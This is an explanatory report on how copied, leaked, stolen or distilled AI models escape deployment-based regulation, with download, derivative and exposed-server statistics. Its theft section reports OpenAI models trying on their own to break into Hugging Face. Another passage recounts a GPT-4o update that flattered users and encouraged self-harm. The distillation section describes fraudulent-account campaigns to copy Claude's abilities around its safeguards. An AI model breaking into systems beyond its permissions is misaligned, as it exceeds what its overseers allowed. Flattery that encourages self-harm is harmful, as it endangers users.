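# How far AI model risks extend beyond the deployment context where they are regulated

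## What does it mean to regulate an AI model by where it is used?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply when someone uses it. If an employer screens job applicants with an AI system, or a hospital sorts scans with one, the law places duties on that employer or hospital. These duties are often lighter if the organisation is small or the task is harmless. Such laws regulate a model's deployment context, which is the operator, users, purpose and safeguards around one running instance of the model.

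But a model is also a set of computer files that people can copy. Someone with a copy can run the same model in another country, for another purpose and without the safeguards. How much this matters depends on who gets the copies and what they do with them.

### Models, systems and operators

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Its weights are the learned numbers in that calculation, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. SB 53, a 2025 California statute on advanced AI, defines weights in much the same way (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

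Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through a service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model.

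Users interact with an AI system, which includes more than the model's weights. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed regulations, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term, and 43 of an AI model. They propose defining a model as the trained weights plus the architecture (the specification of the calculation that uses the weights), and a system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the world. Under these definitions, a chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a database that the software searches for answers are both outside the model. Either can change the system's behaviour a great deal, but neither is transferred with the weights. EU law makes a similar distinction. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*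 describes a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Safeguards also exist at both levels. Filtering the chatbot's answers or banning an abusive account is a system-level safeguard, while training the model to refuse harmful requests is a model-level one, because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows why the boundary matters to a regulator. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban over the collection and use of personal data in training, then lifted it after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the restrictions applied to the service, while the data may already have been part of the model.

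This report refers to three roles. The developer trains the original model. The operator runs a model and controls who can access it. A downstream modifier changes a model that someone else developed, producing a derivative model. They most often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further at a small fraction of the original cost. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists health tech, finance and marketing as sectors where firms repurpose general models in this way. One company can fill all three roles, or three unrelated parties can each fill one.

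### Three ways to trigger a rule

A size-based rule depends on how many people use a system, or on the revenue or staff of the firm behind it. SB 53 requires developers of very large models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before.

A use-based rule depends on what the system is for. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring. The duties for those systems will start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* describes.

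A model-based rule depends on the model, whoever uses it. The usual measure is training compute, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider then has duties under the EU AI Act.

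Legislators can combine these triggers. SB 53 covers only models above 10^26 FLOP and also applies the revenue test. California had already tried the same FLOP threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

A size trigger is attractive because it leaves small firms alone. California's legislators stated that aim in SB 53, saying they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for regulating by firm. They suggest a threshold such as $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development. A high threshold, they argue, spares start-ups and lets a small number of technically competent officials focus on the companies where the danger is greatest. Their argument depends partly on a forecast that, for the foreseeable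 future, those same companies will mostly build and control the most widely deployed systems. If control of powerful models becomes widespread, the forecast will be wrong and the argument weaker. California's legislators also recognized that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation might then be necessary.

Use triggers are attractive for a different reason. When a system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can complain and the employer can answer for the decision. A regulator can concentrate on uses like that and leave low-risk ones, such as spelling checkers, alone. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes the hope behind this approach as keeping AI's benefits while dealing with the most serious harms, and compares it with food safety rules in the EU and financial supervision in Australia.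 The comparison with financial supervision also shows a weakness in the approach. A supervisor knows where a bank operates, but a model can be copied quickly and used in many places unknown to the regulator.

### A clinic with 200 users

In an invented example, a developer trains a language model and licenses the weights to a small software firm, which fine-tunes them on medical text. A clinic runs the fine-tuned model on its own server as an assistant that drafts letters and answers questions about medicines for 200 staff and patients. The clinic has a good reason to hold the weights itself, since patient records then never leave the building.

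A rule on this deployment has plenty to work with. The clinic has an address and a licence to lose. An inspector can demand that it limit the assistant to certain tasks, keep logs, have a nurse approve any advice on doses, and report mistakes. Now suppose that the weights reach a thousand other operators whom nobody has identified. (The routes by which this happens are the subject of the next section.)

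| | At the clinic | Across the thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 people with accounts | Anyone each new operator lets in |
| Purpose | Written down and open to inspection | Whatever each operator wants |
| Filters and standing instructions | The clinic installs them | None, unless the operator adds some |
| Human checks | A nurse approves advice on doses | Up to the operator |
| Records | Logs that an inspector can read | None that a regulator knows how to find |
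| Correcting a fault | The clinic installs corrected weights | Each operator chooses whether to update |
| Stopping | The clinic switches the assistant off | No single party can switch off every copy |

The weights are identical in both columns. And the clinic may be in perfect compliance throughout, because nothing in its own deployment has changed.

Some laws still apply to copies of the model. A hospital that runs a copy comes under the same use-based rules as the clinic, if the authorities know about it, and fraud committed with a copy is still fraud. But these laws are enforced case by case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based regime, the police would have 10,000 cases, and the developer of the model behind the agents would not necessarily face any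 consequence.

European definitions show how much these rules rely on a known operator. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist with a copy at home is therefore not a deployer. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, but a bare file of weights may come with none of these. The Act also defines a "recall" as an attempt to get a system back from deployers or put it out of use, but there is no list of deployers to contact for the thousand copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the release of open-weight models is irreversible.

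The thousand operators are not necessarily dangerous. Some might be other clinics, perhaps in places with poor internet connections or working in languages the developer did not support. Tse and colleagues count both uses among the main benefits of open weights, along with independent scrutiny and cheaper research. Their point about risk is that a change in the deployment environment can considerably alter a model's risk even when its capabilities stay the same, and that once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see where the model is being used.

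### The rule reaches one term of a sum

A little arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. For any one copy, the expected harm over a year is roughly

uses × chance of harm per use × severity

and the harm across all copies is the sum of these products, one for the clinic and one for each of the others. The AI Act has two of the three ingredients, since it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The number of uses turns that into a total.

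The following figures are hypothetical. The clinic's 200 users each ask the assistant ten questions a day on 250 working days, which makes 500,000 uses a year. With the safeguards in place, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and each harm counts as one unit of severity, so the clinic's term is 5. Each of the thousand copies gets 10,000 uses a year, and without safeguards one use in 20,000 causes harm, so together the copies add 500. A strict new rule that halves the clinic's rate of harm would reduce the total from 505 to 502.5, or by about half of one percent.

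Different made-up numbers give different answers. If most of the copies sit unused on hard drives and the average is ten uses a year, the copies add only 0.5 units of harm, and the clinic accounts for about nine tenths of the total. The deployment rule then targets the main source of harm. A single severe harm can shift the result the other way. If one person with one copy causes a harm of 1,000 units, that is about twice all the other harm in the first example. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured, and it depends mostly on how heavily people use the copies and on the worst thing the model can help them do.

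The sum also includes harm that people could have caused anyway with a search engine or an older model. Only the extra harm, which researchers call the marginal risk, can fairly be attributed to the copying, and it should be weighed against the benefits of the copies.

If the developer trains a safeguard into the weights, or leaves some dangerous knowledge out of them, the chance of harm falls in every term of the formula for as long as nobody reverses the change. This is the basic appeal of a model-based rule, but the benefit depends heavily on how long such changes last once other people have the weights.

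### How the worry was first put

Two papers from 2023 each set out half of this argument. They share several contributors, and both came from large groups that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists the features of a deployment that raise or lower its risk. They include scale (how many people use the model, how often, and how many applications are built on it), forbidden uses, the range of tasks, and how far the system can act without a person. The list also covers which tools the system can operate, how closely the provider monitors and filters outputs, and how deep users' access is, including whether they can fine-tune the model. These are meant as settings that a developer could adjust as test results came in, which works as long as the developer still controls them. The paper also warns that a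 model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly low-risk setting, and argues that regulators should be able to assess the setting and the model separately.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls the spread of dangerous AI capabilities the "proliferation problem". The most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. If a developer created a dangerous capability, perhaps unknowingly, it could soon reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises. The paper describes rules for particular sectors as valuable but likely to miss some of the most severe risks.

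Their evidence was five cases in which other people obtained a model or built a similar one, after delays ranging from none to about two years. Only two cases involved the original weights. Nvidia published StyleGAN, a generator of photorealistic faces, and users posted Meta's language model LLaMA online within a week of its limited release to researchers. In the other three, somebody built a new model with similar abilities, as when a group of researchers reproduced DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2. A rule about copying weights would not cover these rebuilt models. They said that the cases were not necessarily typical and that some were beneficial or benign. They also thought that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough for the severe harms they had in mind, so their warning was about later models.

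By August 2026 the premise had appeared in international documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and the models cannot be recalled after release. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. They argue that a closed model can have a higher risk threshold because its operator's controls reduce some of the danger, so tests before an open release should trigger concern at a lower level of risk.

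## By what routes does a model leave its operator's hands?

The thousand unidentified operators in the clinic example could have got their copies in several ways. The developer might have published the weights, an employee might have passed them on, or someone might have stolen them. Someone without the original weights could also have rebuilt the model from published code or trained a substitute on its answers.

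Each route gives the recipient something different. Weights, code, training recipes and training data are model artifacts, meaning parts of a model that people can copy, and someone who has one may lack the others. The missing artifacts determine how much money and skill the recipient needs to get the model running.

### Publishing the weights

Deliberate publication is the simplest route. The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, usually with a licence and a short program for running them. Recipients need only hardware, which they can rent.

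The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models under a presidential order and found that recipients can change a model in ways its developer never planned. Several of the methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. These changes usually take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

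The developer loses control over the model and can no longer see how it is used, since the privacy that protects a clinic's records also hides misuse. Nor can the developer get the files back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have downloaded the files can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. However, NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands, so some large-scale use may still be stopped even if the files cannot be recovered.

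Developers can also choose something between fully open and fully closed release. They can release a model in stages, attach a licence that forbids certain uses (though such licences are hard to enforce), or give the weights only to vetted researchers, as Meta tried in 2023.

### Leaks, and the case of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It made the code for running them available to anyone but gave the weights only to applicants it approved. It considered requests case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use.

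The models were unusually attractive to copy. Meta had trained fairly small models on a lot of text, reasoning that the cost of running a model eventually matters more than the cost of training it. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on most benchmarks. At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

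On 3 March somebody put Meta's model weights on BitTorrent, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. The same day, a user proposed adding that link to the official documentation on Meta's code page, and a day later someone proposed linking to copies on Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied within days. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright notice against a script on GitHub that downloaded the weights, and GitHub removed it the next day. The model still kept spreading among BitTorrent users.

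Cheap derivatives followed almost at once. In mid-March a Stanford group described Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 training examples, and less than $100 on the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors, or 24 processor-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had reported for training the original model. In a small blind comparison by the Stanford team, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times. The comparison tested short everyday instructions, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable.

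The Stanford researchers who built Alpaca did not need the leak, since they were the kind of researchers Meta intended to give access to. But they published their training method, and the leak allowed people Meta had never approved to follow it. Hobbyists were soon doing so with a single consumer graphics card. Stanford took its public demonstration offline within days, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but this did not affect the versions other people had made. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for download and allowed most commercial uses.

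A later leak is closer to the clinic's situation. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong language model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file carried a watermark, which may help to trace a leak but cannot reverse it. Each customer that holds weights on its own server, as the clinic does, adds another place from which they can leak.

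### Theft

Someone who steals a model gets the same files as someone who downloads a leak, but the public may not learn of the theft because the thief has no need to post them. The developer still has the original files and can keep serving customers without noticing the theft.

The most detailed public study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It catalogues 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, covering software, buildings and people. It also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to leading states that make the theft a priority. A criminal group in the middle class might have ten skilled people, several months and $1 million, while a state in the top class might have a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Each class has a matching security level, meaning the protection that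 would probably stop it. The RAND team judged that nobody could yet reach the highest level, and that getting there would require help from governments.

Their advice begins with basic measures, such as keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and cutting the number of people who can read them. Wide deployment makes this harder, because every extra data centre or licensed customer adds a place to guard. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tightened its security in May 2025, its measures included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are large files, so the limit gives staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said the new standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

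There is no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026, but victims may not know about a theft and have reasons to keep quiet if they do. Smaller companies have certainly had models stolen. NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, confirmed in October 2022 that intruders had entered its code repositories, and its image model was soon circulating as a torrent.

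The confirmed cases since then involve something other than stolen weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, which would help someone build the infrastructure to train a model. In July OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, which fended them off with some effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Criminals also steal the digital keys that paying customers use to reach closed models. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An operator can end a thief's access by cancelling the stolen key, but has no such remedy for stolen weights.

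### Code, applications and recipes

People can also copy the software around a model or the instructions for making one. What else they need depends on whether what they copy includes trained weights.

DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, included the model's weights and ran on ordinary Windows and Linux computers. Its anonymous maker had adapted published research code for altering images and trained it on more than 10,000 photographs. The news site Motherboard reported on the program on 26 June 2019, and the maker voluntarily withdrew it the next day, saying that the probability of misuse was too high. His response was about as quick and complete as a regulator could hope for from an operator.

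But the program ran on the buyer's own machine, so customers already had everything they needed to keep using it. The maker expected copies to be shared. Within weeks people were offering the original and modified versions on file-sharing networks and GitHub, and GitHub removed several of them. The makers then sold the program to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, according to Deeptrace, a company that tracked such fakes, and others kept rebuilding and improving it. If DeepNude had been a website that processed photographs on its own server, shutting down the server would have stopped that service, though rivals could still have built another from the same research code.

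Rebuilding a model from a published description takes far more resources than copying its weights. Meta's paper on LLaMA described training data drawn entirely from public sources, and in April 2023 the company Together AI started RedPajama, a project to recreate that dataset, with about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Matching the largest LLaMA model still required training it. Meta's figure for that run converts to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which was feasible for companies and well-funded laboratories but not for a hobbyist with one graphics card.

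When other researchers have read and understood a developer's method, the developer keeps its weights and loses only its lead, but nobody can withdraw the method.

### Distillation

Distillation also leaves the original weights where they are. The recipient collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the possible answers. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they train on that.

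For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's actual next token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only about 0.1. This is the same calculation that developers use for training on ordinary text. The text just happens to come from another model.

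Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade the student's attempts, and those grades can serve as rewards in further training. Its written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can imitate the steps as well as the result. The recipient needs a decent base model, computing power and access to the teacher.

Developers often make cheaper versions of their own models by training smaller models on their outputs, and this can take surprisingly little material. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to train six smaller open-weight models, some of which did very well on mathematics tests.

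#### The allegations of 2026

The dispute is about distilling someone else's closed model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures for some of them.

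| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | February |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | April to June | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | September |
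| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The other two companies in the September report were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

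*Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made similar claims against DeepSeek and that the accused firms had not responded by 20 July. TechInformed had earlier asked the three companies named in February for comment and received no answer. Alibaba also did not respond in June to a request for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

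The White House made its own accusation on 22 July, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, a new open-weight model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). This time a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, responded, joking on X that since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on the 15th, the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange, along with objections from AI experts that officials had offered no evidence and that a model's output is not under copyright.

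Xian's arithmetic is less decisive than it looks. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the gap is about five weeks. That is still very short for training a large model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled examples near the end of training. Anthropic said that when it released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

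However, detailed public evidence supports the charge that Moonshot distilled Claude, but much less supports Kratsios's claim that it distilled Fable. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and the others in September targeted Anthropic's Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic described was by Zhipu, which gave up.

China's commerce ministry answered on the companies' behalf, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral and common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had taken the same two positions in July, and CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, remarks on the combination of denying that Chinese firms had distilled American models and saying that everyone distils. The ministry also said that many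 American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least one, the start-up Thinking Machines, did use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this involved no false accounts.

The figures all come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and defended export controls in its February post. It based its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and account data that outsiders cannot inspect, although it said that industry partners had corroborated some of the attributions. The number of exchanges measures how much the companies collected, but there is little public evidence of how much their models improved as a result.

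In September, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them and returned Claude's answers. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, an inspector enforcing deployment rules on one of those services would have examined the wrong model, and the customers' data went to a company they had never dealt with.

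#### Why similar scores can hide missing abilities

A model trained on another model's answers sees only part of what that model can do. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested the effect of this by fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, but not its knowledge.

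Those students were small models. A large laboratory starts with a much stronger base model and may also have the teacher's reasoning, so it should get more out of the same method. But the student can still have gaps where the teacher refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3, which trailed the best American models by far more at attacking software than its general scores would suggest. Claude's filters block advanced requests of that kind, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples. This is the outlet's inference, and the government institutes that ran the tests did not examine it. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into that subject.

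Anthropic's own research, by contrast, found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Both accounts could be partly true. According to Anthropic, Zhipu abandoned its attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills because the filters made the results worse, and it then turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. The filters seem to have made one narrow skill harder to copy directly, but they don't guarantee limits on what the student will be able to do, so a regulator would have to test the student itself.

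The operator can ban the accounts, but it cannot get back the answers its model has already given, and another company holds the student model's weights. If that company publishes them, the student can spread by the first route in the table below.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient must supply | What the original operator loses | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Weights, usually with code to run them and a licence | Hardware | Control over use, and sight of it | Hosts can delete their copies, but downloads remain |
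| Leak (LLaMA, Miqu) | Weights, sometimes in compressed form | Hardware, and some skill if there are no instructions | The same, plus the choice of who has access | Takedowns work only on hosts that can be identified |
| Theft (NovelAI) | Weights, and perhaps code and internal documents | The means to break in, then hardware | Exclusive possession, perhaps without knowing it | Only if the thief is caught before making more copies |
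| Application with weights inside (DeepNude) | A complete working program | An ordinary computer | Control over every copy already sold or shared | The maker can stop selling it, but copies still run |
| Code or training recipe (RedPajama) | A method, and sometimes data | Computing power for training, skill and any missing data | Its lead over competitors | No, once others have learned the method |
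| Distillation | Answers, marks and sometimes reasoning | A base model, computing power for training, and access to the teacher | Exclusive hold on some abilities | Bans stop further collection, but the student remains |

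## How many copies are there, and who can run them?

The figure of a thousand copies in the clinic example was made up. Nobody knows the true number for a real model, because people who run a copy at home or in an office have no reason to tell anyone. Researchers count what they can see, mostly traffic on public download sites and servers left open to the internet.

### Downloads

The most widely used download counts come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT, using the site's own records and, from July 2025, daily snapshots of each model's total. By March 2026, these models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the figure a year earlier. By 23 May, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads and DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million. But about three quarters of all the downloads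 were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

Download counts can overstate how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count any web request for a model's files, so a firm whose test software fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year without anybody using it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so there are plainly not 25 million machines running it. The count can also be far too low, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. People who get the files from another site, over BitTorrent or on a colleague's hard drive aren't counted.

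Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to make download counts more reliable. They used Hugging Face's full logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. That left 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and classifiers, with 2.2 billion downloads in total. Lambert and Brand counted almost as many downloads from 1,500 models, over a different period and without the one-per-day limit, which suggests that the total depends heavily on the counting rule.

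A few very large models raised the average size of models downloaded in 2025 to 20.8 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, small enough for a phone. Most downloads are therefore of models that could do little towards the worst harms, so the billions of total downloads are a poor measure of how far the dangerous ones have spread.

Even so, the large models are spreading fast enough to make mistakes hard to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot roll back the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded, and that model was getting over 3 million downloads a month.

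### Whose models they are

Chinese models now lead in downloads, although the size of the lead depends on how downloads are attributed. Lambert and Brand sorted models by the location of the developer's headquarters and found 1.15 billion downloads for China by March 2026, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of China's total. China had passed the United States the previous summer.

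That gives China about 56 per cent. For models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues put China at only 17.1 per cent, just ahead of the United States at 15.8. The two estimates cover different dates and mixes of models, but they also differ in attribution, because Longpre and colleagues credit each download to whoever uploaded the file. More than half of the downloads were credited to unaffiliated individuals and online groups. Three groups that specialise in compressing and repackaging other people's models had over 22 per cent between them. If someone downloads a compressed Qwen model from one of these groups, the download counts for the group and not for Alibaba. A government that wants to place duties on the developer of a widely copied model may therefore find that the developer is a foreign company and that the user got the files from somebody else.

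Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosted models and so records actual use. Among the most-used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and choice of models are unrepresentative. Its data still show that downloads can be a poor measure of use. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2 per cent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter but no comparable share of downloads.

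### Family trees

Many people who download a model change it and upload the result. Hugging Face lets them tag the parent model, so researchers can trace which models derive from which. By February 2026, 70 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted were based on Chinese models.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the tags and documentation for 1.86 million models. In one of their examples, 18 models had been made directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the 18 had further models made from them, yet the family tree had grown to 147 models over five generations.

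Licences and documentation can change when a model is adapted. In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-and-child pairs, or roughly 48,000, the child had a different licence, mostly one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids sexually explicit chatbots and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. When developers changed the licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often chose one of two standard licences that contain neither condition. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may break the original agreement. The child's documentation is also about half as long as the parent's. This matters for use-based rules because a system's "intended purpose" under the EU's AI Act depends on the provider's documents.

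The trees leave out derivatives that were uploaded without the tag or never uploaded at all. The clinic's assistant would be missing from every count so far, because the software firm got the weights under a private licence and did not release its fine-tuned version.

### Servers left open to the internet

Scans of the internet can find some of the copies that people run themselves. Most published scans look for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone send it requests.

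SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan run with the internet-mapping company Censys that found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30 per cent were in China (The Hacker News, 2026). Many were short-lived, with 36 per cent appearing only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for three quarters of the sightings.

A count for a single day is much lower. *Ollama Drama* (Censys, 2025) found 21,100 machines in a one-day search in September 2025, but many looked like decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Removing the suspicious ones left 10,600, of which about 1,500 answered at least one of the two harmless questions Censys sent them. In the same month, a team at Cisco found 1,139 open servers through the search engine Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated Cisco's query in April 2026 and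 found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama. The number is probably growing, but any particular growth rate is unreliable. Censys (2026) reports a rise of about 60 per cent in nine months, to 294,000 internet addresses, for a broader group of 43 AI tools, some of which don't hold a model.

These counts cover only badly configured servers. They leave out any clinic that set up its server properly and most people running a model on a laptop, and each counted machine could have one user or hundreds. Finding a machine doesn't identify its owner either. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, depending on the method, and over half were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband.

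The scans are more useful for measuring model size. Of the models Censys found running, 87 per cent took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only 0.07 per cent took up 500 gigabytes or more.

### The hardware arithmetic

Memory explains most of that pattern. To run at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in memory, and they need

number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers have usually published weights at two bytes each. At that size, the 27 billion weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B should take 54 gigabytes, and the actual files come to about 56, according to the sizes in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Quantization to four bits, or half a byte, per weight cuts the size to a quarter. Of the formats SentinelLABS saw, 72 per cent were four-bit.

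| Model | Number of weights | Memory at half a byte each | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | about 14 GB | A gaming PC with a good graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | A workstation, or one 80 GB data-centre chip |
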